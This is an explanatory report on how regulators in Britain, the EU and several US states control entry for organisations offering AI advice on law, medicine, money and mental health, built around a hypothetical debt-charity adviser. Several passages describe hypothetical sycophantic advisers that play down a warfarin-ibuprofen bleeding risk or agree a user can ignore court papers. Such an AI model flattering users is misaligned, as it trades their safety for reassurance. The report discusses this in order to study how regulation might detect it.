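# Entry controls for organisations that offer AI advice on law, medicine, money and mental health

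## What is an entry control, and what kind of AI advice would it cover?

An entry control is a legal condition that an organisation must meet before or when it starts offering a service. Taxi firms, banks and surgeons are all subject to entry controls. In the past few years, companies, charities and courts have begun to offer the public AI systems that do part of the work of a lawyer, doctor, financial adviser or therapist, and governments now have to decide what these organisations should do before offering them. Their answers so far range from no requirements to a ban, and vary by field, by country and, in the United States, by state.

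People already take housing disputes, debts and family problems to AI tools. Around 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help with it, according to *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, published in June 2026 by the Legal Services Board, which oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers there. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT on financial matters, according to *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator.

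### Information and advice

An AI adviser is an AI system that applies law, medicine, finance or psychology to one person's circumstances. A tenant uploads an eviction notice and asks how to answer it by Friday. A patient lists the medicines in her cupboard and asks whether she can add a painkiller. A man of 58 with two pensions asks which to draw on first. A student who has barely slept for a week describes his panic attacks and asks how to stop them. A good reply to each of them depends on facts only they could supply.

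General information does not depend on such facts. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for American legal regulators, illustrates the difference with a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to throw out a case before trial. Anyone may explain what the motion does, because that is information. Telling a tenant to file one because the landlord broke the lease is advice, which American states generally reserve for lawyers.

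Finance has a more exact definition. The FCA's *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions* defines a "personal recommendation" as one that a firm presents as suitable for the person receiving it, or bases on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public does not count. A bank can therefore suggest on its website that all its customers take some step to earn more interest, but it may be making a personal recommendation if it also sends the suggestion to particular customers. This boundary applies to firms the FCA has already authorised. An unauthorised firm generally commits an offence by giving any investment advice.

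American device rules make a similar distinction in medicine. Software that supports health professionals can be exempt from device regulation, but it fails one of the tests for exemption if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". The Food and Drug Administration changed its reading of that test in 2026, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the new reading "a bit confusing".

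These lines are hard to apply to a chatbot because they were developed for things with a fixed text or a human author. In 1967 an American court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling book of advice on estate planning, and the conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* recounts. Unlike a book, a chatbot doesn't give every reader the same words. Bednarz and colleagues describe a series of tools that regulators might want to distinguish: one identifies an uploaded eviction notice, another adds a step-by-step guide to the legal process, and another recommends how this particular tenant should respond. One chatbot can do all of this within a couple of minutes, without anyone at the company deciding to start giving advice.

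Tailoring also makes the tools much more useful. Use of the Los Angeles Superior Court's traffic assistance tool more than tripled when the court redesigned it to draw on the user's citation, Bednarz and colleagues report, while a family law chatbot with no access to the facts of a case reached only 60% accuracy and was too unreliable to deploy. This evidence is limited to two tools, and heavier use doesn't necessarily mean better results in court. Still, a rule that limited every chatbot to general information would probably keep some of the better products from the public.

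A disclaimer also doesn't settle whether an AI tool is giving advice. The FCA accepts that a fair and well-worded one may help a firm avoid presenting an investment as suitable for a particular customer. But Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI tools are making it trickier to navigate the line* reports that OpenAI's update reminding users not to rely on its tools for legal advice would not change how ChatGPT behaves. The Mills Review warned that a chatbot's recommendations may come to resemble regulated advice if they continue and adapt over time, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. For pensions and investments, Britain has since 6 April 2026 had a regulated category called targeted support, which Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap* places between generic guidance and full advice. This gives firms more room, but they now have two boundaries to watch instead of one.

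### Deployers and developers

Suppose a debt charity puts a chatbot on its website, using a model that an AI company trained. The charity is the deployer, the organisation that offers the system to users under its own name, whether or not it built the model. The AI company is the developer, the organisation that trains the model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

A regulator has good reasons to target the deployer, in this case the charity. The charity chose the purpose, wrote the instructions that steer the model, decides when a human takes over, and receives the complaints. But it cannot retrain the model, and it may be too small to test it well. Only the developer can correct a training fault at its source, and one correction may repair hundreds of products. However, the developer may not know that the charity uses its model for debt advice.

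Laws differ on which organisations they cover. In Colorado, a non-lawyer engages in unlicensed practice by "owning or controlling" a bot that interactively offers services involving legal judgment. That wording fits the deployer most naturally. A California law on health advice, described below, covers whoever "develops or deploys" the system. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece that proposes duties for both developers and deployers, including accuracy testing and record-keeping, and rejects licensing the algorithm itself.

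The EU AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" differently from this report. Under *Article 3*, providers include anyone who has an AI system developed and puts it into service under their own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. A start-up that commissions a therapy chatbot and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider under the Act.

### Four controls

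The standard way of sorting entry controls concerns people and comes from the economist Milton Friedman. His *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) distinguished three levels of control over occupations and argued that the state should be slow to use any of them.

Under registration, people in an occupation must put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to be listed. Under certification, an agency vouches for a person's skill but cannot stop others from doing the same work. When Friedman wrote, anybody in most American states could be an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could put CPA after their names. Under licensing, people must satisfy a recognised authority before they can do the work, and anyone who works without a licence can be fined or jailed.

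For AI advisers, the list needs a lighter measure, notification, in which the deployer tells an authority that its service exists but needs no approval to operate. Registration requires the deployer to enter the service on an official list before operating it. Modern registers usually require some basic disclosures too, and the authority can often remove an entry, which goes further than Friedman's version. In certification, a body states that a service meets a standard, but uncertified services may still operate unless the law provides otherwise. Licensing prohibits operating without prior permission, which the authority grants after an assessment and can withdraw.

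That order reflects how closely anyone examines the service. It doesn't quite match how restrictive the controls are, because an adviser may trade without certification but not without registration. The names can also mislead. The Legal Services Board has never used its powers to accredit voluntary schemes and publish registers of accredited providers. In March 2026 its chief executive, Richard Orpin, said the time was coming to consider using them, according to Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*. Such a register would be a form of certification, since a firm could stay in business without joining it.

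Friedman matched each control to a different problem. A list can deter fraud, because a passenger robbed by a taxi driver at night need only remember the number in the cab to identify him. If customers cannot judge quality, certification gives them the information and leaves the choice to them. He thought the best argument for licensing was harm that spreads beyond the customer, such as an epidemic set off by an incompetent physician. Even so, he found it hard to see any case in which licensing was justified and certification was not. He would have disliked notification too. He objected that registration encourages a drift towards a society in which everyone must "inform authorities what he plans to do before he does it", and he expected each control to grow into the next.

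His case for certification depends on the certificate describing something fairly stable. A certified accountant is the same person next month, whereas a deployer can change the model behind a chatbot overnight. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, raises a related difficulty for human professionals. A licence certifies a person's judgment, and it is unclear what it certifies once a model has done much of the judging. Lovén suggests, among other things, certifying particular AI-assisted workflows, much as aviation separates a pilot's certificate from the ratings for particular types of aircraft. The suggestion is only a sketch, and Lovén acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically extended such schemes to medicine or law.

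### Titles and activities

A law can protect a title, which works like certification, or reserve an activity for approved people, which is licensing. Friedman's example of title protection is architects. In some states, only people who had passed an examination could call themselves architects, but anyone could charge for advice on building a house.

England and Wales restrict both certain legal work and claims to be a barrister. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* lists six kinds of work that only authorised or exempt people may do, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and preparing probate papers. Legal advice is not on the list, so a company can sell AI advice on a tenancy dispute without permission, but it may not issue the court claim. It is a separate offence to pose as a barrister.

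American rules on health advice are split in the same way. California's older title rules covered only individuals or corporations that passed themselves off as medical providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, extends those rules to AI systems whose advertising or functions imply that a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* treats an AI system that presents itself as a licence-holder as unlicensed practice. Tennessee and Idaho have passed similar bans on chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (April 2026).

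The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* reserves the activity of therapy by barring anyone from offering it to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed individual conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. If the owner of a chatbot that treats anxiety stopped it from introducing itself as a licensed psychologist, the Californian bill would no longer prohibit the chatbot, but in Illinois the owner would still risk a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

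### Sandboxes, safe harbours and bans

A sandbox is separate from the four controls. It is a temporary, supervised permission that waives specified rules for a named firm, which accepts limits and provides data in return. Ontario's sandbox deems participating firms' services not to be "legal services" while they take part. In June 2026, Britain announced an AI Growth Lab, where legal technology companies can try products in real conditions under supervision before a full launch.

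A safe harbour protects a deployer from prosecution or liability if it meets stated conditions, such as giving a disclaimer. Colorado has a similar arrangement for legal services. Since September 2025, the state office that polices unlicensed legal practice has had a policy of generally not prosecuting providers that meet a list of conditions, including oversight by a lawyer and a clear statement that the provider is not a lawyer. The office says the policy is not a safe harbour. A deployer cannot use it as a defence when a customer sues, and the office can withdraw it.

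An outright ban can look like a licensing rule. Illinois licenses therapists, but only an individual can hold a licence, so the owner of a therapy chatbot cannot apply for one.

### Ignorance and flattery

Two AI advisers each tell a man on the blood thinner warfarin that he can take ibuprofen for back pain, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. One lacks information about this risk and gives everyone the same wrong answer. The other describes the danger correctly when a pharmacist asks, but plays it down for a user who writes that he is in pain and badly wants to hear that it will be fine.

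The first adviser lacks competence. The second shows an alignment failure, meaning it pursues or rewards the wrong thing, in this case the user's relief at the expense of his health. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. Professional licensing treats the two problems separately in people, using education to address competence, and ethical standards, discipline and duties to clients to address loyalty. An entry control that consisted only of a written examination, for example on drug interactions, would catch the first adviser but not the second.

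### What is in dispute

How strict an entry control should be depends on disputed facts. One dispute is whether easy entry brings useful help to people who would otherwise have none. In more than 75% of civil cases in American state courts, at least one party has no lawyer. Bednarz and colleagues say vague practice rules discourage tools that might help, though they concede that evidence on consumer outcomes is limited. Another dispute is about the scale of errors. A poor solicitor misadvises her own clients, but a fault in one AI adviser can recur wherever the same question comes up. That may justify checks before launch, or it may simply make the fault easier to find and fix.

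Capture is Friedman's old complaint that the trade itself pushes for licensing and ends up with a monopoly. A demanding licence might now suit either of two groups of incumbents, the professions and the large AI companies. The newest dispute, over detection, is about whether any test before launch would expose an adviser like the second one above. If such failures come to light only when worried people start asking it questions, they are left to lawsuits, fines and recalls.

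## What would one AI adviser have to do under each of the four controls?

Suppose a debt charity wants to offer an AI adviser to people being sued by creditors. A user photographs the court papers. The adviser finds the deadline for replying, asks how old the debt is, explains any defence and drafts a reply for the user to send. The charity is the deployer. It uses another company's model and has assembled a library of court rules for the adviser to draw on.

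The adviser could do serious damage because it lacks information or because it tends to agree with users. In some American states, a small payment on an old debt restarts the period in which the creditor can sue. If the charity's library lacks that rule, the adviser may suggest a goodwill payment that makes the user lose a complete defence. Or a frightened user may write that the debt surely isn't his, so he can ignore the papers. The adviser may agree even though it has the correct rule, and a defendant who doesn't reply usually loses by default.

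The charity is invented, but the instruments below are real except under licensing, where the closest models for authorising a single AI service are academic proposals.

### Filing a policy in Utah

Utah has a form of notification for mental health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, took effect in May 2025. It gives suppliers an affirmative defence, which they must prove, if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its professional licensing law. To use the defence, a supplier must have written a safety policy, filed it with the state, kept records on the underlying model and its training data, and followed the policy at the time of the alleged violation. A supplier may launch without filing, but it then cannot use the defence.

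If Utah extended this arrangement to debt advice, the charity would fill in a form like the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026). It would give its contact details, attach its policy, pay $400 and sign a statement that the policy meets the legal requirements. Naming the licensed professionals who had worked on the policy would be optional. The division rejects incomplete applications, but HB 452 doesn't require it to judge whether a policy is good, and a supplier doesn't need the division's approval to operate.

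The required contents are more demanding than the procedure. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists, takes reports of harmful conversations and responds to emergencies. It must also explain how the supplier puts users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit", which amounts to a duty of loyalty. The supplier must test the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards to ensure that it poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. For the charity, the equivalent benchmark would be a competent debt lawyer, though the charity might fairly object that most of its users would otherwise have no lawyer.

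However, the charity would file only a description of its tests and could keep the results private. Officials would therefore accept an excellent procedure even if the resulting adviser flattered its users. Any real examination would come later, when the state brought a case and the charity had to prove that it had followed its filed policy. This gives the policy some force, but it also gives suppliers a reason to promise no more than the fifteen procedures the law lists, because breaking any requirement of the policy forfeits the defence.

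The protection doesn't cover lawsuits by users the chatbot has harmed, and the state can still bring its own case. Some duties also apply whether or not the supplier files. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first session, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The state can impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. The filing is a public record, but few people in a crisis are likely to ask to see it.

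The division's own web page, *Mental Health Chatbot*, calls the document a "registration policy", although no supplier has to be on any list.

### The EU database

The EU AI Act contains a true registration duty. *Article 49*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers of most systems on the Act's high-risk list to register themselves and the system in an EU database before launch. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the eight areas on that list, Annex III, as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy.

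The charity's adviser does not fall under the justice entry. That entry covers systems that help a judicial authority research or apply the law, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Defendants and their lawyers don't act on a court's behalf, so the entry doesn't cover their tools. A system that helps a defendant answer a debt claim is therefore not high-risk, although one that drafts payment orders for a judge in undisputed debt claims is.

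The database will include some tools that do much less than the charity's adviser. A system that only sorts a court's incoming claims by type can be exempt from high-risk status because its task is narrow, but its provider must still register it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the Commission tried and failed to drop the duty to register such exempted systems. The simplest explanation is that the list covers uses of AI by bodies with power over people. A judge's order binds the defendant, whereas he can ignore the charity's advice. That is a sensible reason to worry about courts, but a defendant who follows bad advice can also lose his case because of it.

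Most other advice is also missing from the database, because Annex III has no entry for investment advice or therapy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a medical adviser can become high-risk by another route, if it is a product that EU law already subjects to outside assessment. But only Annex III systems need to register, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database. The database will therefore include a lender's credit-scoring system but generally not the AI adviser that a borrower consults about the loan.

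Suppose the EU added debt advice to the list. The charity, as what the Act calls the provider, would have to prove its identity, supply instructions for use and upload a declaration that the system conforms with the Act. Providers of most Annex III systems base that declaration on their own assessment. The provider must also keep its entry up to date, according to the list of required information reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. Article 49 doesn't require an official to approve the entry before launch. If the charity instead used another company's ready-made adviser, it would only be a deployer, and private deployers don't have to register.

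A user could learn from the entry who was responsible for the adviser and what it was for, but not whether it calculates deadlines correctly. The register would be more useful to inspectors, who can't examine a service they don't know exists. High-risk status also brings duties on risk management, data and human oversight, and authorities can order a system off the market. Much of the protection would come from those duties, and the register would mainly help officials enforce them.

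None of this is fully in operation yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It didn't expressly postpone the duty to register under Article 49, which is in a different part of the Act. But it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

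### What an ISO certificate covers

The best-known certificate for organisations that use AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI. The charity would write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on users, train its staff, audit itself and fix any problems it found. An outside auditor would read the documents, interview staff and check that they did what the documents described. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter checks each year.

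The charity could launch before or after an audit, or without one. If it lost its certificate, it could keep operating unless a funder or a court had made certification a condition of working with it.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes certification of this kind as answering the question "Did you follow the right procedures?", which means an organisation can pass while running a biased or unsafe system. Saparning is arguing for a rival scheme, but the criticism is sound. Two debt charities could hold the same certificate because both list wrong advice about old debts as a risk, review complaints every month and keep minutes. Yet one charity's AI adviser might handle old debts correctly 95 times in 100, and the other's only 70. An auditor could properly pass both, because the standard sets no pass mark for advice on debt and the auditor needn't know any debt law.

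Accreditation doesn't close this gap. In the standards system, an accreditation body checks that auditors are competent and independent, which makes the audit more trustworthy but doesn't change what it covers. The certificate still has some value, because a charity that logs complaints and has someone in charge of acting on them will probably fix a fault sooner than one that doesn't. But a user who sees the badge beside the chat window may take it as a judgment on the answers.

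A certificate could instead cover the adviser's answers. Debt lawyers might write several hundred mock cases, including some in which the user clearly hopes for the wrong answer, and mark the adviser's replies. This would be much closer to what Friedman had in mind. But the result would apply only to the version tested, whereas a management certificate can stay valid through any number of new models.

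### Permission for one deployment

Under licensing, the charity would have to wait for approval. Regulators normally license a person or a firm, as England's solicitors' regulator did in 2025 with Garfield.Law, an AI-based firm that pursues unpaid debts. Saparning proposes licensing each deployment instead. The same model might then be licensed to explain court forms but not to recommend a defence.

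In this scheme a deployment has six parts: the model, the data, the actions the system can take, the role of human supervisors, the technical controls for stopping it, and the intended use. The applicant submits evidence such as red-team findings (from deliberate attempts to make the system fail), security statements and a monitoring plan. If a required item is missing, the application stops or goes to a human reviewer. Otherwise the assessor scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of records. A deployment has to reach the threshold on every dimension to pass, so a high score for risk presumably means low risk.

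Suppose every threshold is 70 and the charity's adviser scores 88, 61, 80, 90 and 85. Its average is almost 81, but it fails because its alignment score is 61. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also clear the threshold, so an alignment score of 74 with a range of 68 to 80 would fail. Requiring a pass on every score is attractive for advice because good record-keeping can't make up for an adviser that tells people what they want to hear.

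An approved deployment receives a digitally signed certificate that states its permitted scope, any conditions and an expiry date. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in the law. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the certificate's status automatically.

No agreed test gives a debt adviser a score out of 100 for how readily it flatters, and a precise threshold is worth little if the score is guesswork. Even errors of fact are difficult to score. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, describes a check that compares a system's statements with a trusted set of documents. If the charity's library supported three of the four statements in a reply, the reply would score 0.75, and with a threshold of 0.85 it would go to a human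 for review.

A regulator would have to decide whether 0.85 was the right threshold. A higher one catches more errors but also sends more correct replies to the charity's staff, who may not have time to read them. The check also wouldn't help if the library lacked the rule on part payments. Chaturvedi and colleagues also describe asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement among its replies, but a model that gives the same wrong answer each time passes that test. A licensing authority would need debt lawyers, statisticians and people who know how to test models, whereas Utah's filing system needs someone to check that the form is complete.

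In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of permission for AI agents, systems that act towards a goal without a human approving each step. The charity's adviser would become an agent if it sent the reply to the court itself or negotiated with the creditor's own AI. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that would tie each agent to at least one identified legal person. While the agent worked, software would check its proposed acts against machine-readable legal rules, and the agent's authority could end at any time.

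This would let a creditor or an injured user identify whom to sue. It might also stop the agent from agreeing to a settlement above a limit the user had set. It is much less suited to judging advice, because whether a user should settle depends on the user's case, not the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

### The four controls compared

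The table applies each control to the charity as though the law covered debt advice. The licensing column follows Saparning's proposal, which no regulator has adopted.

| | Notification (Utah's filing) | Registration (EU database) | Certification (ISO/IEC 42001) | Licensing (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the charity files | Contact details, safety policy, signed statement and fee | Proof of identity, system details, instructions and its own declaration of conformity | Policies, risk assessments and internal audit records | A description of the exact deployment, with test results and a monitoring plan |
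| Who examines it | An official checks that it is complete | Nobody has to before launch; inspectors may later | A private auditor | The licensing authority or its assessor |
| Evidence needed | A description of how the charity tests the adviser | Documents that support the declaration | Signs that staff follow the procedures | Scores above every threshold |
| When the service may start | At any time | Once the charity has registered | At any time | After approval |
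| After a model update | The charity files a revised policy if the policy changes | The charity corrects its entry | The charity follows its own procedure for changes | The authority reassesses the deployment |
| How permission is lost | There is none to lose, but breaking the policy forfeits the defence | An authority orders the system off the market | The auditor withdraws the certificate; the service may continue | The certificate expires or the authority revokes it; the service stops |
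| What users learn | That the adviser is AI, and the policy if they ask for it | Who is responsible and what the system is for | That the charity has audited procedures | That an authority approved this use |
| What the regulator must be able to judge | Whether the papers are complete and, in a dispute, whether the charity followed them | Whether a service belongs on the list | Whether auditors are competent | Whether the advice is good enough and the tests prove it |

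### When the model changes

Developers change models, safety filters and built-in instructions after release, and deployers change their own instructions and document libraries. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one in use the following week.

Suppose the charity tests its adviser in January and receives a licence in April. In June the developer releases a new model and announces that it will withdraw the old one in the autumn. The new model makes fewer mistakes about court rules but is quicker to agree with anxious users. Saparning's definition of a deployment includes the model, so a new model is strictly a new deployment and needs a new decision.

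The charity could keep the old model for as long as the developer offered it, but it would miss the improvements, including any fixes for faults its own users had reported. Or it could apply again for each new model. If an assessment took three months and a new model arrived every four, the approved version would be the newest one for only one month in every four. A charity probably couldn't run several applications at once, as a large company could.

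A regulator might approve some kinds of change in advance, as the FDA does for certain medical devices. The charity could add new court rules to its library without asking, if it reran a fixed set of mock cases, but it would need new permission to replace the model. Small changes are hard to tell from large ones. Adding a one-line instruction to be warm and reassuring might do more harm than replacing the model.

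European law already has a version of this problem. High-risk systems that are on the market before December 2027 come under the new rules only if their designs change significantly after that date. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the regulation doesn't explain how much change is enough. A company that replaced the model behind an unchanged website would have to guess whether the new rules applied. The rule also gives owners of older systems a reason to put off redesigning them, even when a redesign would make them safer.

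Utah's system handles model updates more easily than a licence that goes out of date every few months, because the supplier files revisions to its policy, not to the model. Under HB 452 a supplier "may" file these revisions, while the form requires it to submit them promptly. If the charity had promised to test each new model before using it, it could switch models without new paperwork. It would lose its defence if it skipped the test, but the state would not see the results of the tests it ran.

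A filed policy or a management certificate stays valid when the charity changes its model because it contains so little about the advice users receive. A licence based on test results would contain much more, but would go out of date sooner. A regulator could give the charity lasting permission and require it to rerun an agreed set of tests at every significant change and send in the results before the new version goes live. The regulator would then have to read those results within days. It would also need the power to make the charity return to its previous model, which works only while the developer still offers that model.

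## What must a deployer do before offering AI legal advice?

In most American states, a company that offers AI legal advice risks prosecution for unlicensed practice. In England and Wales, it usually needs no licence, because most legal advice is not restricted to authorised providers.

American bans on unlicensed legal practice are broad, and the penalties look severe. Georgia bars everyone but licensed attorneys from giving legal advice, and unlicensed practice in Texas can carry two to ten years in prison, according to *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a policy paper from the National Center for State Courts. Unusually, Alaska penalises only people who pose as lawyers. Prosecutions are rare, and disputes often begin with a complaint from a lawyer, not a customer. Even so, a small risk may stop a legal aid group from launching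 a tool. Regulators have tried three ways of allowing AI advisers: licensing the firm, supervising it in a regulatory sandbox, and exempting it if it meets certain conditions.

### Licensing the firm in England

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in spring 2025. It was the first firm the SRA had allowed to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and guides them through the small claims process as far as trial.

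Before approving the firm, the SRA asked its owners how they would check the quality of work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The software cannot propose case law, which language models are prone to inventing, and it takes no step until the client approves. The firm also agreed to watch claims more closely during the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Another deployer can use the SRA's announcement to work out what to prepare, but it doesn't include an accuracy score or the length of the review.

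The limit on case law probably does Garfield's clients little harm, since a builder chasing an unpaid invoice seldom needs a precedent. Client approval is a weaker safeguard, because the builder can check the amount and the customer's name but may not know that he has waited too long to sue.

*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Garfield also uses a system of fixed rules to keep overall control of its language model, and has a lawyer check each document the model helps to write. Garfield's chief executive, Philip Young, says the lawyers seldom need to change anything and that human review may soon be more of a risk than a benefit. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Even if he is right, the named solicitor is still useful, because a client whose claim is ruined needs someone to hold responsible and an insurer to pay.

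In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, which advises on visas, sponsorship and citizenship. The regulator said it had approved the firm "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate". LawFairy applies coded versions of the immigration rules and flags questions of judgment, such as whether an applicant is credible, for a human. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned that such a system may not detect when someone's circumstances fit an exception missing from its code. He also questioned whether complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgment.

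Both firms work in narrow fields and rely heavily on fixed rules, so it is hard to tell from their approval how the SRA would treat a chatbot that advised freely on any dispute. The company behind such a chatbot might never need to apply. If it gave only advice outside the reserved legal activities, it could operate without a named solicitor, insurance or any limit on the cases it cites. Immigration advice is an exception because a separate statute restricts who may give it. The SRA scrutinises firms that have already chosen cautious designs, while users of the riskier product have to rely on general consumer law and the courts.

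### Utah's sandbox

Utah ran the best-known American experiment with prior approval. In August 2020, its Supreme Court opened a sandbox in which companies could apply to offer services that would otherwise count as unlicensed practice of law. The court's working group on AI and legal technology described the results in a draft report dated 26 August 2026, which is in the papers for the court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026).

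The sandbox produced almost no services of the kind its designers had imagined. It authorised one service with little or no lawyer involvement, which never launched and later withdrew. It also authorised three that combined software with some work by lawyers. One covered personal injury and other areas, and another reviewed contracts. The third, Rasa Legal, helped people clear criminal records and has since left the sandbox.

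Two full-time employees did most of the work, and a volunteer board met monthly to vet applicants. No technology experts took part. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a separate sandbox, has five staff and has supervised only three entities since May 2024. At least one of the five has expertise in machine learning, and the office consulted therapists before it authorised an AI therapy app. The staff presumably have other duties too, but careful vetting would probably still be expensive if hundreds of AI advisers applied.

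Sandbox customers made few complaints relative to the number of services they received, and NCSC cites a five-year Stanford study that found benefits to many consumers and little evidence of harm. The working group is more cautious because the sandbox collected limited data, especially at first, and traditional lawyers have no similar complaints line for comparison. In any case, a low complaint rate among services that involve lawyers is weak evidence that a chatbot can safely draft a tenant's defence by itself.

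The sandbox opened more than two years before ChatGPT, which partly explains the result. According to the working group, AI could handle complex legal tasks by 2025, but it reached consumers directly, "without the entities seeking authorization from anyone". Companies also had reason to stay out, since the rules kept changing, vetting could be slow, and a temporary permission is a risky basis for a business. The *ABA Journal* reported in March 2025 that nearly 30 entities might leave after Utah tightened its requirements. SixFifty, an early applicant, now operates outside the sandbox and relies on disclaimers.

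The working group advises other states to design their data collection before they open a sandbox, to staff it with more than two people and to bring in technical experts. It does not recommend keeping Utah's sandbox open in case someone builds a fully autonomous AI lawyer. If a company sought a licence for one, the court could ask the AI office for help.

The group also decided against copying the English system of reserving particular activities, because it thought AI's capabilities were changing too fast for a list to last. That objection seems too strong, because filing a claim in someone's name is the same act whether a solicitor, a volunteer or a language model drafted the claim, and a list of such acts needn't change with each new model.

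Other places are still pursuing supervised trials. Bednarz and colleagues report that Washington launched a pilot in October 2025 that will let nonlawyers build tools that give legal advice, and that Minnesota's bar association asked the state's Supreme Court in the same month to consider an AI sandbox.

### The National Center for State Courts' options

The NCSC paper sets out three options that American states can use alone or together. The most detailed is an exemption for AI legal tools whose providers register. A provider would register before launch and renew every year. It would have to disclose that no attorney provides the service, test the tool's accuracy regularly, protect users' data and give them a way to report errors. The regulator could audit the provider and suspend or revoke its registration.

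The model is a North Carolina law that grew out of a legal fight between the state bar and LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online. Providers of document software there pay up to $100 to register, and a local lawyer must review each blank template. The bar may not refuse a registration, so this is registration in Friedman's original sense. Providers also may not exclude their liability to customers, and NCSC's proposal has the same rule.

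NCSC's model wording does not apply to general-purpose AI platforms, even when people use them for legal problems. A charity that built a tool for tenants would have to register and test it, but the company behind the chatbot those tenants already use would not. Read literally, the wording would also deny that company the exemption from the old rules on unlicensed practice, which the drafters probably did not intend.

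Another option is a sandbox. An independent organisation could run it and certify providers, which would spare the state the expense. Providers would then need certification to qualify for the exemption.

The last option is to penalise only people who pose as lawyers, as Alaska does. A company could then sell any kind of legal advice outside the courtroom if it made clear that its product was not an attorney. NCSC would rely on market forces, reputation, consumer law and ordinary lawsuits to protect users. Reputation works reasonably well for restaurants because customers return and can judge the meal, but a tenant may face eviction only once, and if he loses he may never find out that his adviser missed a good defence.

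### Exemptions in Texas, Colorado and Utah

Texas sets the lightest condition. Its statute excludes books, forms, "computer software, or similar products" from the practice of law if they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. The deployer doesn't have to file anything, involve a lawyer or test the product. NCSC observes that the wording of the exclusion doesn't limit it to software that fills in forms. A court might still hesitate to treat a long conversation about one person's eviction as a product similar to a book.

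Colorado's non-prosecution policy, a three-year pilot, has many more conditions. It requires a lawyer, who may supervise the service or act as its compliance officer. Users must acknowledge that they are not getting a lawyer's advice and accept the privacy terms. The deployer may not advertise its service as equal to a lawyer's or guarantee a result, and it must refund fees for work it doesn't complete. It must take reasonable steps to prevent invented cases and to warn users who risk losing a legal right. The policy excludes matters that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, and those that may affect a child's safety or someone's parental rights.

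No official checks these conditions before launch, so each deployer decides for itself whether it qualifies. The regulator lacks the staff to search for violations and would probably learn of a breach from a complaint. The Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue September 8 2026* (2026) still directed readers to the policy and explained that the office considers actual or potential harm to consumers when deciding whether to prosecute.

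Bednarz and colleagues found much disagreement about the lawyer requirement. It raises costs, and a lawyer may know little about testing a model or writing a screen that a frightened user can follow. The lawyer could also break professional ethics rules by taking part. The policy only promises not to prosecute, so the service may still count as practising law, and Bednarz and colleagues think Colorado needs to clarify whether a lawyer who helps to run it breaks those rules. The best justification for the requirement is that the office can already discipline lawyers, so it can act against one if users come to harm.

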